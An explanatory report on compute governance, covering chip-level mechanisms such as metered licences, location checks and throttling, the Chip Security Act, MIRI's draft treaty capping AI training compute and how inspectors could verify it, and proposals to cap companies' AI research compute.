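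*New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* cites these cards as a precedent for chip-based rules. Nvidia showed that a manufacturer can slow one kind of work on a mass-market product without slowing other work. But Ethereum mining was an unusually easy target because every miner had to run the same published algorithm, whereas AI developers can rewrite their programs whenever they like. Even with the limiter, the cards could still mine some other cryptocurrencies at full speed.

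### Limiting connections

Most proposals for AI chips restrict which chips can work together or count operations whatever their purpose, which avoids the need to recognise AI. They build on security features that data-centre chips already have. The H100, for example, leaves the factory with a secret key that it can use to sign messages, and it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

One proposal is to store in each chip a list of the other chips it may exchange data with at high speed. In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND described a version called the "fixed set". Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 such mechanisms, that chips in an authorised group, or pod, would have fast links to one another and slow links to everything else.

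A fixed connection list limits the size of a cluster, and therefore its combined speed. A pod of 256 H100s cannot exceed about 2.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 16 bits. *Keep the Future Human* suggests connection lists as one way to limit the speed of a running model. But they would do little to limit the number of copies. Llama 3.1 405B fits on one server of eight H100s at 8-bit precision, so a company with 10,000 such servers could run 10,000 separate copies without any forbidden connections. The same restrictions would also apply to a pod whether it simulates weather or trains a chatbot.

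How well a fixed set of chips works depends on how slow the outside links are. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) discusses a proposal, on which BIS had asked for comments, to keep traffic outside the pod below 1 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for links inside an H100 server. If two pods training a 100-billion-parameter model need to exchange 200 gigabytes of updates, the exchange takes 200 seconds when each pod has 1 GB/s in total. It takes less than one second when each of the 256 chips has its own 1 GB/s, so the limit achieves very little in that case.

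Even the stricter version allows training methods that exchange updates rarely. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in 2024 were spread across several continents and combined their results once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 200-gigabyte exchange would occupy a 1 GB/s link less than a tenth of the time. Ansari found no published analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while allowing ordinary scientific computing.

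### Metering operations

A metered licence limits the total number of operations a chip can do before it needs new permission. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides the design into a licence, a meter and a throttling action, which work together as follows:

1. A regulator issues a digital licence that allows a particular chip a set number of operations, and signs it with a private key.
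2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can change. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, the chip also generates a fresh random number for each licence, which stops the owner from using the same one twice.
3. The meter subtracts operations from the allowance as the chip works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives another licence.

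In RAND's version, a chip without a licence drops to 1% of its normal performance, which would leave one H100 with about 10^13 FLOP/s. But 100,000 unlicensed H100s would still have the combined speed of 1,000 licensed ones, which is Aguirre's reporting threshold.

A licence of this kind works as a speed limit only if it covers a short period. An H100 can do about 8.5 × 10^19 operations a day at its 16-bit peak. A daily allowance of 10^19 would keep its average speed to no more than 12% of that peak, but the owner could use the whole allowance in under three hours at full speed. To limit speed at every moment, the chip would have to divide the allowance among periods of seconds or less and enforce each part with its own clock.

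The meter could count clock cycles or joules instead of operations, which would avoid having to decide how much a 4-bit operation counts. However, clock cycles pass even when the arithmetic units are waiting for data, so an H100 generating text for a single user would use up an allowance of cycles as fast as one training a model at full speed.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licences as a "pause button". If governments became alarmed, they could stop renewing the licences, and chips already in data centres around the world would slow down as their allowances ran out. If chips hold a month's allowance, a failure at the licensing office does little harm, but a pause can take a month to work.

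### Signed usage reports

A chip could also report its work without restricting it. The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and data traffic. If the chip signed these figures with its secret key, a regulator could confirm which chip had produced them and that nobody had changed them on the way. The reports would show the speed the chip achieved, so a law could limit that instead of its theoretical peak speed.

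The counters do not record what the operations were for, but researchers have had some success in inferring this from other signals. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using power consumption, network traffic and each chip's activity. Another clue is the share of instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total, since neural networks do this so often. But nobody has systematically tested these methods against operators who try to disguise their work.

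Yonadav Shavit has proposed keeping more detailed records of training runs. Firmware would save the model's parameters at intervals and compute a short digital fingerprint of them. Inspectors could later collect the fingerprints from a sample of chips, repeat parts of the declared training and check whether the results match. This would let a developer prove how a model was made, though Shavit says secure and efficient methods for this still need to be developed.

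### Slowing the chip directly

The proposals so far control speed by limiting the number of chips or how many operations they may perform. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) studies a more direct method, which slows a chip by restricting its internal memory. Ma and Forzani ran language-model calculations on a simulated A100 and varied the size, speed and delay of the memory that feeds its arithmetic units.

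Cutting the chip's shared cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading of prompts by 80% but hardly affected the writing of answers. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed the writing of answers. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a tenth of a millisecond. The extra circuits were negligible for a processor of that size.

A chip throttled in this way would do much less work, but its theoretical peak and its TPP would stay the same. A law that counted peak speed would therefore treat the chip the same whether or not the operator used the throttle. Ma and Forzani leave open what would trigger the throttle. They suggest either a signed command from a trusted authority or a detector on the chip that recognises dangerous behaviour. The detector would require advances in understanding what AI models are doing. Nobody has built their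 throttle into a real chip.

### Readiness and security

Ansari rates each mechanism by the most advanced version that anyone has publicly documented:

| Mechanism | What it controls | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Connection lists and bandwidth limits in the chip | Size of a cluster | Speculative |
| Metering of operations in the chip | Total operations, or speed over short periods | Needs research and development |
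| Licences enforced by the chip | Total operations, or all use | Needs research and development |
| Signed reports | Nothing directly | Near-term with existing features; needs research to resist determined attackers |
| Location checks by signal timing | Nothing directly | Near-term |

A meter would be cheapest to build from the H100's existing counters, but Nvidia designed them to help programmers find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. Petrie would instead spread about 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each able to shut off a piece of essential circuitry. With 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would use 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for protection against attackers who try to extract their secrets by measuring the chip's power use.

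*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a third design, flexHEG, which puts the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor. All data and instructions must pass through this second processor. Because it runs ordinary software, regulators could change its rules without replacing the hardware. It could check licences, count operations or prove that a developer had not used certain training data. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would erase its secrets and could permanently disable the chip.

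The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) expresses confidence that some variant of flexHEG is technically feasible, but calls for more research into whether it can be secure enough. The researchers expect strong physical protection to take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

RAND similarly concluded that existing features protect a customer's data from other users of a rented machine but "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". This is a serious gap for a speed limit, because the person with the strongest reason to remove the limit often owns the chip.

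CNAS (2024) recommends adding protection in stages. Manufacturers could first put a simple operating licence into the firmware of exported chips. They could then make the hardware tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves permanent marks, and later make it tamper-proof, which would reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full system, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough. If the companies had begun when the report appeared in January 2024, most of the necessary chips would have been in place between mid-2029 and early 2032.

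Similar technology is already common in commercial products. Intel sells server processors with some functions that customers must buy a licence to unlock, and Apple can remotely lock a stolen phone. The attackers are weaker in these cases, however. A business that breaks Intel's lock saves a fee and risks a lawsuit, while a government that removed a speed limit might gain a military advantage.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

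Congress has concentrated on a simpler feature, proof of a chip's location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to reduce smuggling to China. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would require "chip security mechanisms" in AI chips that need an export licence, and exporters would have to report evidence of diversion or tampering. The Senate version allowed 180 days to add location checks, with stronger protections to follow (PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*), but the bill would not limit the chips' speed.

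A location check can rely on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and returns it, and the server measures the delay. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal's round trip was at most 3,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly cannot be in mainland China. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can make it seem nearer only if another device answers with the chip's secret key.

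Ansari cites an estimate that the whole system would need only a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. A chip could also use the result to enforce a limit, for example by slowing down or shutting off if it cannot prove that it is in an approved country.

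The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. A co-founder of the server company Super Micro had been indicted a week earlier, accused of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the new urgency to that indictment. By July, senators planned to add the bill to the annual defence act (Sen. Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In mid-November, it was still only under consideration for the Senate's version of the act.

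By then the draft had become fairly flexible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three ways to track chips: inspecting facilities, accepting statements from companies, or receiving location signals from the chips. Only the location signals require a new feature in the chip.

Manufacturers have reportedly said different things in public and in private about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked for confirmation (Bot Mutiny,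 *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026).

Foster's account is plausible because Nvidia has already built much of the technology. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays. Nvidia presented it as an optional tool for data-centre operators to monitor their own machines. An owner who plans to smuggle chips can decline to install it, so the check would be of little use against smuggling unless a law made it compulsory.

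Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would reward people who report illegal exports and would require no changes to chips. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

### Objections and replies

A new hardware feature would not cover the millions of AI chips already in use, just as the Lite Hash Rate limit did not cover older cards. Supporters reply that firmware updates could add basic licences or location checks to recent chips, but owners who expect a restriction have good reason to refuse the update. Old chips also become less important as faster ones replace them, though a low speed limit on new chips would keep unrestricted old ones useful for longer.

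Ansari distinguishes three kinds of opponent who might tamper with chips. Ordinary companies mostly look for software flaws, which manufacturers can largely prevent with signed firmware. Well-funded criminal or private groups could attack some chips physically. A national laboratory could probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but would find it uneconomical to repeat the work on thousands. Ansari therefore thinks tamper-evident chips would be enough for a treaty if inspectors could examine samples. This is reasonable for a limit on large clusters, where cheating requires many altered chips. It doesn't cover a government that secretly plants a flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip at once.

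Companies also worry that monitoring would expose their models and customers. A meter needs to disclose perhaps only one signed number per day. A flexHEG device could do more detailed checks inside its enclosure and send out only the result. The Center for AI Safety, which supports the Chip Security Act, says location checks can protect privacy in the same way. However, more private systems give regulators less information. If a chip reports only a total, regulators cannot tell from the report whether a suspicious rise came from a prohibited AI system or a new weather model.

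The dispute over who would control the licences is harder to settle with better engineering, because a government that can withhold licences can switch off another country's data centres. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in the H20, citing American calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued publicly against kill switches, because hackers might hijack them.

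*Keep the Future Human* suggests dividing this power. Chips could require signatures from, say, three of five authorities, so that no single government could shut them down or keep them running. Petrie and colleagues have suggested requiring approval from a majority of a group of governments. Nobody has produced a detailed design, and countries that don't make advanced chips would still have to trust those that do. Publishing the design of the flexHEG processor would let other governments look for hidden controls, but they would also need to check that the factory had followed it.

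A limit meant for AI could also slow other science. Climate models and simulations of molecules run on the same chips and often need fast links between thousands of them, so restricting chips to small fixed sets could make some of this research impossible. A regulator could give laboratories more generous licences, but it would then have to trust what they say about how they use the chips.

A chip could limit only operations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which would slow AI and leave 64-bit simulations at full speed. But scientists increasingly use neural networks too, and this limit would slow a protein-prediction program as much as a chatbot. Ansari cites research by Prateek Puri suggesting that the problem would get worse as dangerous systems became smaller, because a limit low enough to block them would disrupt much harmless academic and commercial AI.

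## A proposed treaty limit on chip clusters and how it would be checked

Chips that enforce their own limits are probably years away, so a treaty on AI computing that started sooner would have to rely on inspectors. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a long commentary on enforcement. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The draft limits the total computing used to train a model and, to make that limit enforceable, how much computing speed anyone may have without supervision.

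### The limits in the draft

The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the total at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, but any further training of them would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

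Many developers had already exceeded these limits. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because algorithms improve every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

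Under the proposed treaty, any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s would count as a "covered chip cluster" and could operate only at a declared site monitored by inspectors. The treaty would set no upper limit on the speed of these clusters. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on their territory and register its location, chips, serial numbers and connections. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them.

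### How a limit on speed supports a limit on totals

An unsupervised cluster that is slow enough cannot reach the banned total in a useful time. For 16 H100s at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s

10^24 / (6.3 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

Scher and colleagues give a shorter estimate, two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The table uses their assumptions, and its last column shows how soon after the treaty takes effect they want clusters of each size to be monitored.

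| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Most of the deadlines roughly match the training times, so inspectors would reach most clusters at about the time their owners could first break the limit. Owners of the largest clusters could break it within hours, but those clusters are the easiest to find.

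The calculation assumes that each small cluster works alone. If fifteen clusters of 16 H100s shared one training run over ordinary internet links with no loss of efficiency, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four months. The treaty would treat them as a single illegal cluster, but someone would first have to discover that they were working together.

The memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes is meant to make such sharing harder. In the usual method, every site holds a complete copy of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site at the limit can train a model of about 80 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on about 2 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP. The memory limit therefore hinders secret training of a frontier model, but not a run just over the legal total.

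### The H100-equivalent as a legal unit

The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,824, using the measure from the US export rules. For the H100 these are the same. For newer chips with very fast 4-bit arithmetic, TPP gives a higher rating:

| Chip | Most chips allowed without monitoring, by 16-bit speed | By TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 |
| B300 | 7 | 4 |
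| R200 | 3 | 1 |

A covered cluster is defined by its chips' combined TPP, so the last column probably applies, which would mean that two R200s in one room need a declared site. The limit is about 253,000 TPP, which is 1/47 of the threshold in the US rule on rented chips and less than 1/6,000 of the Biden order's reporting threshold for clusters.

Counting memory as well as speed subjects smaller groups of chips like Nvidia's H20 to monitoring, because the H20 is slow for the amount of memory it has. If only TPP counted, an owner could keep 106 H20s without monitoring. But each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 14 of them exceed the memory limit.

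*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) is an earlier and much simpler draft than MIRI's. It also mainly caps the computing used to develop an AI system, and its preamble ranks the risks from AI alongside those of nuclear war and pandemics. But it leaves governments to negotiate an enforcement agency later, whereas the MIRI draft spells out inspections, registers and deadlines. Andrea Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which does limit operations per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares that plan with seven other proposals and lists its limits as a ban above 10^19 FLOP/s and a licence requirement from 10^17. Both thresholds are a tenth of those in Anthony Aguirre's plan.

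### Counting the chips

Inspectors could start with production and sales records to find out how many chips exist and who first bought them. This is practical because a few companies dominate the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

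Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could account for most of the rest, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. That is about 5% of the total, enough to fill 62,500 clusters of 16 chips. Inspectors with access to manufacturers' books should be able to trace more, but sales records do not show where a chip is now, and smugglers put false buyers in them.

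Inspectors would then visit the declared sites and compare the chips with the register. Their count of racks should be nearly exact, but they would have to test some chips, because the outside of a chip reveals little about its speed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest using cameras to detect tampering or removal, and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Under the MIRI draft, broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so an owner cannot write off chips and repair them elsewhere. Visits to declared sites would not find undeclared clusters.

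A site's electricity use can help outsiders check how many chips it is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, but the conversion depends on the cooling system. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that a busy H100 and its share of the server use about 1 kilowatt and that cooling adds between 30% and 110%. A site with 100,000 H100s could therefore draw between 130 and 210 megawatts.

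The type of chip can matter even more. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Nebraska data centre had the capacity of 199,000 H100s in September 2026, with 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. Epoch projects that the site will have the capacity of 904,000 H100s in 2028, with 395 megawatts. Power per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.2 kilowatts to 0.44. An inspector who measured the power in 2028 but assumed 2026 chips would underestimate the site's capacity by a factor of 2.7.

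Large cooling machines are visible in satellite images, and engineers size them for the heat a building will produce. Epoch AI's *Introducing the frontier data centers hub* reports that combining satellite images with permits and hardware specifications gives a site's capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". But this estimates how much hardware the building can cool, and half of its halls may be empty.

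### Measuring how fast the chips run

All of these checks concern installed capacity. To know how many operations a site has done, inspectors must also learn how heavily its chips were used. Signed reports from the chips would be the most direct evidence if inspectors could trust the chips' counters. A meter on the building's power supply is harder to fake and gives a rough upper limit on the number of operations.

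On Parshall's figures, 16 H100s draw about 26 kilowatts at the meter, including cooling. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation uses about 1,100 megawatt-hours, whether 16 chips run for five years or 1,600 run for 18 days. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilisation, it uses about 460 megawatt-hours. If a site full of H100s used 100 megawatt-hours in a year, it therefore almost certainly wasn't used to train a banned model that year.

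A high power reading proves much less than a low one, because chips draw power even while they wait for data, and a site used to run a model that answers questions all day can use as much electricity as one used to train a model.

The MIRI draft would also let the coalition's technical body cap the FLOP/s, memory bandwidth or numerical precision of chips at declared sites, where this helps to separate permitted work from banned work. The draft suggests no figures for these caps. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the MIRI draft and the catalogue by Scher and Thiergart include such limits. A cap on FLOP/s would slow training a lot. It would hardly affect a chip that generates text for a few users, but it would affect a busy chatbot service much more than that.

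### Telling training from inference

The treaty bans large training runs but lets people keep using existing models, often on the same chips. Inspectors therefore need to know what kind of work a site is doing as well as how much.

Inspectors could measure network traffic between servers, which is one indication of whether a cluster is being used for training. Conventional training produces constant traffic between servers, while servers that answer users' questions (inference) work mostly independently. Inspectors could also replace the fast cables with slow ones, which would allow inference but make conventional training impractical.

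This test can mistake inference for training and can also miss training. A model too large for one server needs fast links even to answer questions. Traffic from reinforcement learning can look like inference, and training methods designed for slow links would also pass. The draft restricts research into these methods, but researchers have already published some of them.

A site's power demand also rises and falls in a regular pattern during training, because all the chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results. Parshall cites work by Kimpson and colleagues, who could tell training from inference by this pattern at a facility's meter. The method does not require access to the customer's data. An operator who expected it could try to obscure the pattern by running other jobs at the same time.

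The strongest check is to repeat some of the work. The operator declares every job, inspectors choose a sample at random, and they run those pieces again on chips they trust. If the operator has lied about a fraction f of the work and inspectors check n random pieces, the chance of catching at least one false declaration is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of declarations are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one false one. The sample can be this small even at a very large site. But in a cluster of 100,000 H100s, 1% of the work is equivalent to the output of 1,000 chips, which could reach the banned total of operations in 12 days. Inspectors would need to sample every few days, or take many more samples to detect a smaller fraction of false declarations.

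Inspectors who repeat a declared run would have to allow for small rounding differences between the two runs without letting the operator use that allowance to hide cheating. They would also need the operator's code and data, which companies guard closely. And repeating declared work would not detect undeclared chips.

If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to check that they stayed off, which is a crude but dependable method.

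Scher and colleagues concede that it is much easier to show that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not capable enough for this to matter much. They also warned that the problem would become harder the longer governments waited, and models have improved a lot since then.

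### Finding sites that nobody declared

The size of the smallest hidden site inspectors can find depends mainly on whether the local government helps them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection works fairly well for sites with at least about 10,000 H100s, but quickly gets worse below that. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

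The figure of 10,000 comes from one test of a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this does not establish a lower limit, since intelligence agencies may have better methods. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a site. They say nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

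Parshall is much more optimistic, because he assumes access to electricity grid data. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about as much power as 20 American homes, so it could not run unnoticed on a household connection. That leaves commercial and industrial buildings. About 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most use far more by day than by night, while a training cluster runs around the clock. Among 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had demand nearly as steady as a training cluster's. Inspectors could visit the few buildings with such steady demand.

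Power companies can also detect a cluster when it starts, using meters on the lines that leave each local substation. At one such point with a load of about 1 megawatt, ordinary equipment caused jumps of 30 to 53 kilowatts during the day, enough to hide a 26-kilowatt cluster. At night, the cluster would cause a jump seven or eight times the normal fluctuation. These results come from accurate billing meters on a university campus, and Parshall found no public data from the cruder meters that most substations use.

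Electricity companies already do similar work. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing power at up to about 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power customers paid for, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. The growers probably took fewer precautions than a well-funded AI project would, and the remainder, though less than 20%, would matter more under a treaty than it does to a power company.

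Someone carefully hiding a cluster would put it inside a factory or office block that already uses at least five times as much power. Parshall accepts that meter data cannot reveal such a site directly, and calculates how many buildings inspectors would have to visit for a 95% chance of finding at least one site in a secret network. He assumes that finding one would lead to the others. In many of his scenarios, inspectors would need to visit about as many buildings as the American workplace safety agency inspects now, some 30,000 a year.

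That assumption makes large networks easier to catch than small ones. Suppose 100,000 buildings could hide a cluster. If 1,000 of them did, about 300 random visits would probably find one. If only 15 did, it would take about 18,000 visits. Fifteen clusters are enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in four months. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* replies that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that technicians would have to visit each one, so some of them would surely talk. This argument is strong for a frontier model but much weaker for a run just over the limit. A small breach is also less dangerous, since dozens of existing models have used more compute.

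Governments are harder to police than private groups. A government controls its own electricity data and could power a secret site without the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that some naval reactors produce over 100 megawatts. Parshall leaves off-grid power for later work. Foreign inspectors would have to rely mostly on satellites, spies and defectors. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, near the smallest size satellites can find, could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in two years, 250 times the legal total.

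To address this, the draft would allow challenge inspections, in which foreign inspectors visit a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country could receive at most 20 a year, far fewer than the thousands in Parshall's scenarios. Domestic inspectors would have to do the rest, and they are little use if their own government is cheating. Every challenge inspection would need the consent of the whole Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so as written, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. A veto would arouse suspicion, but other countries still would not know what was inside the building.

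### Consumer chips and better algorithms

The draft's definition of an AI chip includes hardware that people can repurpose for AI, so gaming cards count. Forty-eight RTX 4090s have a higher combined TPP than 16 H100s. They would draw about 22 kilowatts, excluding cooling, so Parshall's method should work about as well on them as on the H100s. Finding them through sales records would be much harder, because shops sell these cards to millions of people. Scher and colleagues ask governments only for "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone collects enough loose chips to form a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude gaming cards from their analysis.

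Gaming cards would become a more serious problem if algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. The cluster size inspectors must monitor would shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor ordinary home computers, which the MIRI researchers think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

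They propose banning research that makes training cheaper or general AI more capable. They admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limit useful. Enforcing the ban would mean interviewing researchers and keeping track of where they work. The treaty depends on this ban, which is harder to check than the chip limit because a few people with ordinary computers could still make a discovery that no chip inspector would notice.

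### Secrecy and political will

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that inspections thorough enough to reassure one country will often let it spy on the other. An inspector who confirms that a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how quickly the country can assemble chips, how often they break down and which sites do military work. As methods of analysis improve, a rival can learn more from the same records years later. Governments restrict access to prevent this, which leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more inspections.

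Daley compares this with the talks on banning nuclear tests in 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not results from seismology. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspection. The MIRI draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections could be bargained over in the same way.

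To protect secrets, the draft allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. This would probably help persuade armies and intelligence agencies to accept the treaty, but the places where a government would be most likely to hide a project would also get the least scrutiny. Daley recommends monitoring equipment that reveals only whether a site complied and lets the inspected country see exactly what the equipment collected. He regards the idea that such equipment could withstand a hostile government as still conjecture.

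In the version of their proposal presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would sacrifice useful AI abilities and America's technological lead, cause losses for industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information. It would also create opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they expect less abuse than if a few companies built superintelligence. They add that new ways of developing AI could make the treaty less effective, and that the political will for it does not exist.

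MIRI hopes that governments would begin with smaller steps, such as hotlines and voluntary exchanges of information about data centres. It argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing could still stop countries that stayed out. The draft would ultimately allow sabotage or military strikes on those countries' data centres. That threat might deter a small country, but such attacks are hard to imagine against a nuclear power.

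Even two willing governments might not keep such an agreement for decades. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a research pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their computing capacity every six months, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed research would catch up. Detecting a violation in time becomes more expensive, until monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes a deal impossible from the start.

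Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, and they depend on guesses about what each government would gain. But the result does show the importance of a clause that is easy to miss near the end of the MIRI draft's article on chip production. The clause lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If the Council did so, computing capacity would grow more slowly and the pause in Gan's model could last longer. Without such a limit, inspectors would have more chips to track every year, and a country that left the treaty would have more to use.

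## Proposals to cap computing for AI research

MIRI's draft treaty would ban research into more efficient training, a ban that would be hard to enforce. Limiting the computing available for that research would be easier to check. AI companies find better algorithms largely by training many models to see which ideas work, so a company with fewer chips for experiments should improve its algorithms more slowly. The blog post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, by felipecalerof, proposes a yearly cap on the operations that each company may use for research and development. The post, which was online by June 2026, suggests preparing the cap in case governments need it, though its author is unsure that they ever will.

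### A cap, a tax and a backstop

The proposal would set a hard cap on a company's total R&D computing in a year and a separate limit on the operations in any single training run. It would also impose a progressive tax on computing below the cap, starting at an amount high enough to spare small companies.

The levels are left open, but an example shows what kind of limit this is. A cap of 10^27 FLOP a year is also a limit on average speed:

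10^27 / (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

About 80,000 H100s at 40% utilisation run at that speed. A company with more chips could use up its year's allowance early, but the third layer stops it from using the whole allowance on one model.

A limit on training runs alone would miss most of the research. Final training runs take about 10% of R&D computing. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs and producing training data, where companies make most of their algorithmic progress. felipecalerof notes that the 10% figure comes from one estimate for one company in one year, with some support from the accounts of Chinese companies.

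The cap and the tax suit different kinds of harm. If danger rises sharply beyond some rate of progress, a cap is useful because it directly limits the computing used for research. If harm rises gradually, as when society needs time to adapt, a tax lets the most valuable work continue and discourages the rest. Companies will be willing to pay more tax as their research becomes more profitable, so the tax restrains them less each year unless the government raises it. A company could earn a higher cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely.

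### Why not tax tokens, stop data centres or pause training?

A flat tax on tokens raises the price of using AI, but the worst risks come from how capable models are. The tax would apply equally to a frontier model and to a simple program that helps office workers. The post recommends taxing the use of the most capable systems, but only to slow job losses. A moratorium on data centres is even less targeted, since it would also hold back specialised scientific tools such as AlphaFold.

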